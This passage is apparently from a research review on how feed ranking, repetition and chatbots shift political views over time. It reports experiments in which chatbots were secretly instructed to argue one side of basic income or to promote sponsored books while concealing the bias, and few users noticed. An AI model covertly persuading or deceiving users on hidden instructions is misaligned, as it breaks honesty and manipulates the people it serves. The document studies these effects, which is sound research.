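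The experiment on the imitation of Google used the 2016 contest between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Participants searched for up to 15 minutes at a time, and the top results favoured one candidate. The other experiments used the 2019 Australian election, which the researchers chose because Americans would know almost nothing about it. On the imitation of X, people read 14 posts at a time, two of them news alerts attacking one candidate. On the imitation of Alexa, they picked two questions at a time from a list and heard slanted answers. After each of three rounds, participants said how they would vote.

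Epstein and colleagues report the results as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people supporting the favoured candidate. If 100 out of 200 people support the candidate at first and 120 do afterwards, the figure is 20%, although only 10% of the group has changed sides. The table converts their figures into the share supporting the favoured candidate, assuming the group started evenly split.

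| Imitated platform | Growth in supporters after rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Share supporting the candidate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 14.3%, 20.2%, 22.6% | 57%, 60%, 61% |
| X | 49.7%, 61.8%, 69.1% | 75%, 81%, 85% |
| Alexa | 72.1%, 91.2%, 98.6% | 86%, 96%, 99% |

Three doses moved more people than one on every platform, but the effect was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. The same research group's *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* calls the combined impact additive because three doses did more than one. Under the strict formula, three equal doses should have had three times the effect of one, since the rounds followed one another in a single session and left little time for decay. On the imitation of Alexa, the favoured candidate was running out of people to convert. But the participants also rated their preference on an 11-point scale, where most had room to move further,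 and the gains shrank there too.

The very large effects on X and Alexa also depended on participants knowing little about the Australian candidates. They rated their familiarity with them at about 1 out of 10 and had read a roughly 120-word biography of each. Two news alerts can easily decide a hypothetical vote when they make up much of what someone knows about a politician. Familiarity with Clinton and Trump averaged 8 out of 10, and the effects were far smaller. The Google figures are therefore the better guide to a national election, though even those participants were undecided voters asked to research the candidates.

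*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* acknowledges having no evidence on how long any of the shifts lasted. The researchers did not register their methods in advance, and they asked the same questions up to four times in quick succession, which may have led some people to guess what the experiment was about. The comparison groups' answers to the same questions barely changed, but those groups had no consistent slant from which to guess the experiment's purpose.

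Repetition can make a slant easier to spot. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 4.9% of participants suspected bias after one slanted answer from the imitation of Alexa, and 40.7% did after six. Six answers still shifted more votes than one, so suspicion did not cancel the effect.

### Familiarity and fatigue

Psychologists have studied repetition for much longer than political scientists, mostly with simpler materials. Their best-established finding is the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated an average effect of 0.37 SD,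 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

Much of that evidence concerns trivia that participants could neither confirm nor reject. The average effect was only 0.17 SD for news headlines. It was 0.10 SD when people had to judge whether a statement was true on first seeing it, and it reversed when the statement first appeared with a sign that it was false, such as a correction or an unreliable source. But knowledge of a subject does not always prevent the effect. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports it among people whose views the claims contradicted.

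*The Trajectory of Truth* found that repetition raised perceived truth at each of four delays, from a few moments to one month. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later how true each one was. Ratings kept rising with the number of repetitions, but roughly with its logarithm, so each exposure added less than the one before. On a typical curve of this kind, eight exposures have about three times the effect of one, and 27 have less than five times.

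Believing a claim does not always lead to agreeing with a policy. A voter can accept that the rail line will carry 40,000 passengers a day and still oppose it because of the cost. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the classic experiment on repetition and agreement in 1979. They had 193 students listen one, three or five times to a recorded argument for increasing their university's funding. Half heard that this would not affect tuition fees, and the rest that fees would rise by $70 a quarter. According to a university summary, *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell.

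The students also listed what they had been thinking. Critical thoughts became rarer with moderate repetition and more common again after five hearings. The number of arguments a student remembered had almost no relation to how far their opinion moved. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that a few repetitions give people time to appreciate a good argument, but that further repetition makes them bored or feel pressured, and they start to argue back. By contrast, Claypool et al. recount that Garcia-Marques and Mackie varied how often people encountered a message about acid rain and found that people analysed repeated messages less closely. If that is right, repetition could help a weak argument by discouraging scrutiny, whereas on Cacioppo and Petty's account it should mainly help a strong one.

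Neither experiment resembles a campaign that lasts for weeks. *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* comes closer, with advertisements against distracted driving that people saw daily for nearly two weeks. The advertisements made people think about the message and resist it, and did not change their attitudes. Anger grew with each exposure. Few people favour distracted driving, so the advertisements may have had little room to change attitudes. The growing anger would still be a concern for a campaign that texts its supporters every day.

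The effect of repetition also depends on the audience. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* discusses a 2023 experiment in which 845 people repeatedly received messages about climate change. Repetition made the messages more persuasive for people already inclined to accept them and less persuasive for people who were not. The same feed could therefore make Daniel keener on the rail line and a sceptical neighbour more opposed to it, and an average across the two would hide both changes.

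Varying the messages does not guarantee that each exposure will work as well as the last. Feeds and chatbots seldom repeat themselves word for word, which should delay boredom, and advertisers vary their ads for the same reason. But in Epstein's simulation of X, every alert was different, and the second and third rounds still added much less than the first.

Evidence from repeated conversations with AI is only beginning to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on 770 Italian adults who took part in four waves of persuasive conversations. It includes measurements taken after each session, which other researchers can use to study how the effects change. Velez and colleagues ran their covert chatbot for eight weeks and found no clear evidence that its effect grew.

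## How feed ranking changes political views

Social media feeds expose people to far more repetition than any chatbot experiment has so far, and people return to them without being paid. Researchers have tested the political effects of feed ranking by changing thousands of people's real feeds for weeks or months.

### How a reaction shapes the next selection

Most platforms rank posts by how likely people are to click on them, watch them or react to them (Stray, Baker et al., *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Suppose Daniel likes a post from a commuter stuck in traffic. The platform then gives higher scores to the commuter's other posts, to similar posts, and to posts popular with other people who liked this one. Some of them appear near the top the next time he opens the app. Posts about the cost of the rail line start lower down, so he has few chances to react to them. After a few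 rounds, his feed looks quite different from Ruth's.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loop to a two-step model. In the first step, a reader clicks on an article in a ranked list. The chance of a click depends on the article's position and how well its politics match the reader's. Each place further up the list multiplies the chance by a constant, β. If β were 1.2, the first of ten articles would get about five times as many clicks as the last, other things equal.

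In the second step, the click changes the ranking. A plain click adds 1 to the article's score. If the reader also highlights the article, the model's equivalent of liking or sharing it, the click adds 1 + η, so with η at 100, one highlighted click counts as much as 101 plain ones. The model sorts readers into left, centre and right, and multiplies the increase by 1 − λ in the rankings that the other two groups see. With λ at 0 everyone sees the same ranking, and with λ at 1 each group's ranking depends only on its own members' clicks.

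People with extreme views highlight articles more often than moderates do. When the ranking gives highlights a lot of weight, the articles these people like rise, and moderates click on them more because they are near the top. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested this in an experiment in which each participant's clicks changed the ranking that later participants saw. Compared with a neutral ranking, one that combined strong personalisation with a strong reward for highlighting led people to click on more extreme articles and widened the gap between what left-leaning and right-leaning readers chose. Because the experiment changed both settings together, only the simulations separate their effects. The experiment also didn't measure whether participants' opinions changed, only what they clicked on.

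*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) recorded what X users saw in the summer of 2024. Users saw an average of 158 posts a day, about a third of them political, or roughly 2,800 political posts in eight weeks. However, the study excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any politics. Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more reactions than moderate ones. Ranking by reactions might therefore add politics to a feed without favouring hostile posts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* provides a counterexample, in which agitating accounts gained visibility.

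### Meta's experiments in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, jointly tested several changes to the feed. They published the first results in 2023 and reported almost no effect on political attitudes. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta had agreed that it could not block publication.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. There was no significant change in their political knowledge, issue polarisation or affective polarisation, which is the gap between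 how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that left the ranking on but pushed down posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. It involved 23,377 Facebook users and also lasted three months. On a typical day, 143 of the 267 posts seen by a user in the comparison group came from like-minded sources, against 92 of 255 for a user in the treatment group. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, and a smaller share came from the other side.

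None of the eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each measure, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. They also found no group of users that had reacted more strongly, even among those who saw the most political content.

Nyhan and colleagues offer several explanations. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, and Facebook is one source of information among many. Opinions may also be especially hard to change during a presidential campaign. The researchers chose to reduce like-minded content for ethical reasons, and they warn that increasing it might have a larger effect. The experiment also changed feeds for only three months, so it could not show any effects that years of using the ordinary feed had already had.

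### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of switching X's algorithmic feed on and off in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed each person had been using, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two. They offered participants $2.50 to stay on the assigned feed and answer a second survey about seven weeks later. The second survey was completed by 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

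This produced two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed switched it off. The table compares those who switched with those who stayed on the same starting feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Index of conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
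| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Switching the algorithm off had no effects that differed reliably from zero, although that experiment had three times as many participants as the other one and should have detected an effect of 0.12 SD. The effects of switching it on are less certain. The interval for the index runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate. In groups of about 600, the 5.5-point difference on the Trump investigations amounts to about 33 people.

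The shift came mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The researchers did not measure votes, and participants were no more likely to call themselves Republicans. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one researcher's university, suggests that party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues. The experiment does not show whether party identity would have shifted with more time.

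A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, and liberal posts made up 33% and 32%. Politically, the feeds differed most in who was posting. News organisations supplied 11% of the posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists supplied 27% and 22%. Switching the algorithm on also made people use X more. Any of these changes could have contributed to the shift in opinion, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

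The rightward direction may be specific to X at that time. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* used data from February 2023, when Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of 376 users and the algorithmic feeds of 179. The algorithm made right-leaning accounts more visible, but this advantage disappeared after accounting for their posting style, verification status and attention from Musk. With a different owner or different active users, the same kind of ranking might push opinion another way or not at all.

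### Why switching off might change nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Like Daniel's rail enthusiasts, the conservative activists whom users found through the algorithm stay in their feeds after it is turned off. The researchers checked this by comparing chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had never switched. Because these feeds were chronological, the difference must come from whom people followed. It did not exist before the experiment.

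The same explanation could reconcile these results with Meta's. Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had already used a ranked feed, often for years, so moving them to a chronological feed tested the effect of switching the algorithm off. On X, that test also showed no political effect. Experiments that take people off a platform also give some support, because they remove the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

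This explanation warrants caution because the people who switched the algorithm on had all previously chosen the chronological feed, which only 24% of participants used. They were slightly older than other participants, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose to turn off an algorithm may also differ in ways that a survey does not capture, such as wanting more control over what they see. They might react more strongly than most users to an algorithm they had avoided, or notice its slant sooner and resist it. Nobody can run the same test on the other 76%, because they had already been exposed to the algorithm.

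The researchers also did not randomly assign people to follow particular accounts. Switching the algorithm on raised the share who followed any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%, so most participants did not start following one because of the algorithm. Some existing followers may have added more accounts, but new follows among so few people would have to affect their views strongly to sustain the whole effect. Opinions may also last on their own. If years of algorithmic content had changed someone's views, seven weeks without it might be too short to change them back, regardless of which accounts they followed.

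The platforms also differed in that X's algorithm increased the share of political posts, whereas Facebook's and Instagram's reduced it. Turning off Meta's ranking in 2020 may therefore have removed less political influence. If accumulated connections were blocking the effect, newer users should have reacted more, but Nyhan and colleagues found that the effect of their change did not depend on how long someone had been on Facebook. This is only indirect evidence against the explanation, because their experiment kept the algorithm on and changed what it favoured.

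The results conflict less than they appear to, since affective polarisation did not change on X either. Users' opinions shifted only on a few current issues, in one political direction. A direct test would recruit people who are new to a platform, give some of them a ranked feed, and later remove the accounts that the feed had led them to follow.

### Changing which posts rise

Piccardi and colleagues changed the position of hostile political posts within a feed, whereas switching between two existing feeds changes many things at once. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension that intercepted the algorithmic feed before it appeared on screen. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, including support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension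 treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

The study lasted ten days, and the first three were a baseline. For the next week, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. A second added extra hostile posts from the user's own side of politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a comparison group that used the extension with an unaltered feed. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

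People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to including zero. Short questions placed in the feed also found changes in anger and sadness of about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but these had disappeared by the survey the day after the experiment. The researchers did not measure warmth again, so it is unknown how long those changes lasted. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the version published in *Science* in 2025, reports no detectable difference in effects between the parties.

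Taking content away had an effect in this experiment, unlike in the switch to a chronological feed. This is probably because the extension pushed down hostile posts from every source, including accounts the user already followed. That fits Gauthier and colleagues' explanation of their own results. The comparison is loose, however, because Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about the other party, which did not change when people switched feeds on X.

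The two experiments also changed very different numbers of posts. The first moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down the feed, and the second added 11. The effects were still about equal, which might mean that adding a hostile post has more effect than removing one, as Nyhan and colleagues suspected for like-minded content. It might also mean that people would never have scrolled to many of the posts that were moved down, or that two imprecise estimates happened to be close.

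Stray and colleagues extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X simultaneously and ran their study for six months around the 2024 election. Researchers proposed new ranking algorithms, a panel of judges reviewed them, and the team tested five on 9,386 people. Two ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, and a fourth replaced them with posts that went against party stereotypes. The fifth added news from credible outlets.

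On average, the five methods reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 SD. The gap between participants' ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. Only two methods had a reliable effect individually, at about 0.04 SD each: adding news, and ranking constructive posts higher and hostile ones lower. Support for political violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news did not detectably change. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

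Six months of exposure therefore produced no larger an effect than Piccardi and colleagues had measured after a week. The two studies changed different things, so comparing them doesn't test whether effects accumulate, but it gives no sign that small effects of feed ranking build up into large ones. Stray and colleagues think that users had finished adjusting and that the effect would have lasted as long as the new ranking. Two features of their study probably made the effect look smaller. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. The sample also included anyone who kept the extension for at least a week and answered one survey, so some participants had far less than six months of treatment. The final survey had 3,739 responses, compared with 16,823 for the first, though the dropout rate did not differ between groups.

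### What TikTok recommended in 2024

Researchers have not run a comparable experiment on TikTok, where the main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) instead audited TikTok with automated accounts (sock puppets). They analysed 323 week-long runs and more than 280,000 recommended videos over the 27 weeks before the election.

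An earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure. Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended, ten videos at a time with an hour's pause after each batch. The accounts appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Three language models judged from transcripts whether each video was political and which side it took, and the researchers used the majority verdict.

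Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content that matched their party than accounts that started with Democratic ones. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. The differences remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, views and other measures of popularity. Only 23% of the videos had transcripts, but a large sample of the others had a similar partisan mix.

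These figures measure exposure, not its effect on opinion. The accounts watched whatever came next, whereas a person can swipe past an attack on their party within a second, and TikTok may then recommend fewer such videos. The direction of the effect on a real Democrat is also unclear. Piccardi and colleagues point out that showing people more content from the other side reduced polarisation in one field experiment and increased it in another.

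The audit doesn't establish the cause of the imbalance either. TikTok could have built it in, or it could reflect what real viewers of Democratic videos tend to watch next. Outside operators might also have created it, as they allegedly tried to do in Romania.

### Effects that reach everyone at once

All of the experiments on attitudes compared individual users with other users of the same platform. This design can miss indirect effects, because friends, journalists and politicians also influence people's political views and may be responding to the algorithm.

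Suppose a new algorithm would raise support for the rail line by 5 points if a whole country used it. Two points come from what people see in their own feeds. The other three come from friends who have changed their minds, newspapers that cover the line differently and politicians who have noticed which posts do well. An experiment that gives the algorithm to 1,000 scattered users will measure an effect of 2 points, because their friends, newspapers and politicians haven't changed. An experiment that takes the algorithm away from 1,000 people after the whole country has adopted it will also measure 2 points at most, because friends and newspapers still influence both the people who lose the algorithm and those who keep it, so the other 3 points cancel out.

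Stray and colleagues cite research in which less polarised users went on to like and share less polarising posts. If a platform changed everyone's feed, the new ranking would therefore affect each user both directly and through the posts that their friends, whose feeds had also changed, chose to share.

Evidence about the effect on news media comes from changes that Facebook made for all its users. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) estimates that reactions to posts from news outlets fell by about 78% in total as the company gave news a lower priority. After Facebook reversed this change, average reactions per post rose from 633 to 1,193. Public interest in news also changes over time, so these before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, but the recovery strengthens the case that ranking caused the decline. An outlet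 that loses most of its audience on Facebook may cut its political reporting or write to suit another platform. Either response would affect readers who have never used Facebook, and an experiment that changed individual users' feeds would miss it.

Politicians and other people who post for a living have a similar incentive to adapt. A candidate gains nothing by changing style for the few thousand people in an experiment, but if a platform rewarded constructive posts or insults in every feed, some candidates would probably write more of whichever it rewarded. Stray and colleagues believe these incentives could matter even more than the influence of friends, and expect their ranking methods to reduce polarisation further if a platform adopted them for everyone.

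Effects on a whole platform may be larger than effects on individuals, but they don't have to be. Opponents can adapt, and a slant that works on a few unsuspecting users may provoke complaints or drive people away once it reaches millions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for all users at once. Engagement fell by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but it rose in about a third of the months. The simulation covers retweets and not opinions, which are harder to model.

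## Persuasion by chatbots over weeks of ordinary use

Unlike the owner of a feed, a chatbot provider that wants to persuade users on an issue has to wait for them to bring up a related subject. In 2026, Velez and colleagues tested how well covert persuasion works under that constraint. They built an assistant, paid thousands of voters to use it for about three months and secretly instructed it to argue with some of them.

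### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and could search the web and hold spoken conversations. People who already used another chatbot could give the assistant a summary of the information that chatbot had stored about them. During the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant through paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

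The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 people, they added a confidential instruction to the assistant's system prompt to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 people kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but during the final survey they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot, while the other two groups chatted about autumn.

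The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. The assistant could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Another model checked whether each remark sounded natural, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs that sounded forced. For eight weeks, the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

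Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved people towards the side the chatbot had argued for, with 95% intervals in brackets.

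| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to basic income | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had registered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. The upper end of the interval is more informative, since even an effect of 0.07 SD would be only a fifth of the overt conversation's effect.

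Weekly surveys repeated one of the three questions during the eight weeks. The estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD. None differed reliably from zero, and there was no sign of an effect building up.

The overt conversation was less persuasive than in a preliminary experiment with 1,000 people from an online survey panel, where a single conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Survey panels may therefore overstate how much ordinary voters change their views, even when those voters do have the conversation. The conversations may also have differed in other ways.

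### How seldom the subject came up

People in the covert group averaged 65 conversations, and the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them, or just over two per person. If these mentions had been spread randomly, about nine in ten people would have seen at least one. Only 60% did, probably because some people talk to a chatbot about money and work far more than others.

After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. To reach even 60%, the researchers added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. They estimate that reaching the same share without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. All three groups got the changes, which keeps the comparison fair. A real company could add similar features to its own product, though this would take more than editing a system prompt.

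Some mentions of basic income contained no clear argument. When the assistant was supposed to oppose the policy, it often began by conceding the benefits. According to a classifier, the assistant argued its assigned side at least once with 44% of the group, and in an average of 1.2 conversations per person.

Over eight weeks, the average participant therefore received covert persuasion equivalent to roughly one short argument. The flat weekly estimates are less surprising given that, for most of that time, most participants had not yet received any. Because the experiment tested months of use with so little persuasion, it cannot show whether the effects of repeated covert persuasion accumulate.

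The assistant would have had fewer chances to discuss most other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.7% for the war in Iran, 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. About 0.7% concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although the experiment ran in August and September of an election year. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for its chatbot Claude in the last week of September, when about 0.51% of US conversations involved elections or voting and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

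These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who had at least one such conversation is larger. If every conversation had a 0.5% chance of being about the election, someone who had ten conversations a week for eight weeks would have a one in three chance of discussing it at least once. The true share is probably well below a third, because election conversations are likely to cluster among people interested in politics, much as mentions of basic income clustered among some users.

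### Why the doses were weak

The covert effect was smaller than the overt one only partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to raise the issue. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of these additional people had moved as far as people did after the overt conversation, the average effect on the whole group would have been about 0.18 SD, five times the actual effect.

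Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives a complier average causal effect of 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. The covert effect was about a tenth of the overt one. A factor of two came from the many people who heard no argument, and a factor of about five from the argument's smaller effect on those who heard it. Velez and colleagues stress that persuasive conversations seldom arise in ordinary use. By this calculation, the argument's smaller effect mattered more than the lack of exposure, at least once they had raised exposure with the digest and the suggested topics.

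One likely reason is length, since the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical overt one. The remark to Daniel about petrol costs is similarly brief.

The overt conversation also had an advantage in timing, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, whereas a covert remark could be weeks old by then. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation that gave the chatbot an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the survey. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, and the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the overt effect. When the researchers widened the window to a week, the effect fell to 0.059 SD. This suggests that the remarks had a modest effect that soon faded. However, the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and people who discuss money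 the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who gave the assistant more openings to persuade them changed their attitudes more. They replayed each person's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction to predict how often the assistant would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes changed no more. This is weak evidence that additional persuasive conversations don't matter, because if each had the same effect, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which is too little for the experiment to detect.

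### When the subject is guaranteed

A smaller experiment on the same platform shows the effect of a covert instruction when people are certain to discuss its subject. In the third week, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media. They secretly instructed the assistant to argue to some participants that social media is good for mental health, while the others received a balanced account.

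The one-sided assistant moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, about five times the later effect on attitudes toward basic income. The effect was 0.101 SD three weeks after the first measurement and between 0.06 and 0.08 SD several weeks after that. By the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it was 0.03 SD and indistinguishable from zero. These figures imply that a little over 80% of the effect remained from one week to the next, close to the rate implied by Hackenburg and colleagues' one-month follow-up. The researchers did not preregister this experiment. Its comparison group also discussed social media, so the figures measure the effect of the slant, not the whole conversation.

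Shopping is a more extreme case, because people who ask a chatbot for a recommendation are inviting it to influence them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Of the people using an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Instructing the chatbot to hide the promotion reduced the figure to 40.7%, and only 14.6% of participants in that group reported noticing any bias.

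Concealment therefore roughly halved the chatbot's advantage over the search engine. That fits Velez and colleagues' argument that subtle persuasion is weaker, but the remaining effect was large and few people noticed it. The experiment involved only one session, and most people care more about how they vote than about which free book they get. The nearest political equivalent would be a voter asking an assistant to recommend a candidate in a local race they know nothing about.

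A writing assistant also has an immediate opportunity to influence users who are already writing about politics. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. An assistant that suggested text favoring one side changed both what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant's suggestions had determined which ideas they considered. This resembles how a feed creates a slant by selecting what people see. The evidence for this mechanism comes from observing writers, not from an experiment that isolates it.

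Chatbots appear to have much less influence when they are not instructed to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had voters discuss a policy issue with a language model. When the researchers steered the models to persuade, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. When the same models conversed naturally, the researchers detected no effect. They had decided in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, and they could rule out an effect that large.

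### Familiarity and memory

Survey experiments could understate a chatbot's influence if daily use builds trust. Researchers have begun to study how trust changes over days and weeks, but most of these studies don't measure political persuasion.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. With all three, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, rated it as more competent and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalisation did not make closeness or perceived competence grow faster. Every group had daily conversations, so some of the increases might reflect changing topics or growing familiarity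 with the questions.

Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice, by 0.35 SD for the version with memory and 0.41 SD for the one with a profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people find it intrusive when a chatbot knows things about them before they have a relationship with it. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the version with memory had nothing stored about them on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have been put off by the extra instructions both personalised versions had on how to tailor their replies. The gap narrowed over the five days, mainly for the version with a profile.

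*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal matters and others UK policy debates. The researchers varied how warm and friendly the chatbot was by altering the model's internal activity. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Over the month, people became sadder when conversations ended, especially with the warm versions. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on its appeal, even though people clearly noticed that it remembered them.

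If these results extend to political persuasion, an assistant could gain influence because people are used to it, even if it has not learned what persuades them. Velez and colleagues found only weak evidence of this. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Italian data in *Talk2AI* come closer to repeated persuasion, because each participant discussed the same topic with the same model every week. The topics were climate change, math anxiety and health misinformation. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments and not to let the participant change the subject. After ten turns, participants rated from 1 to 100 how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

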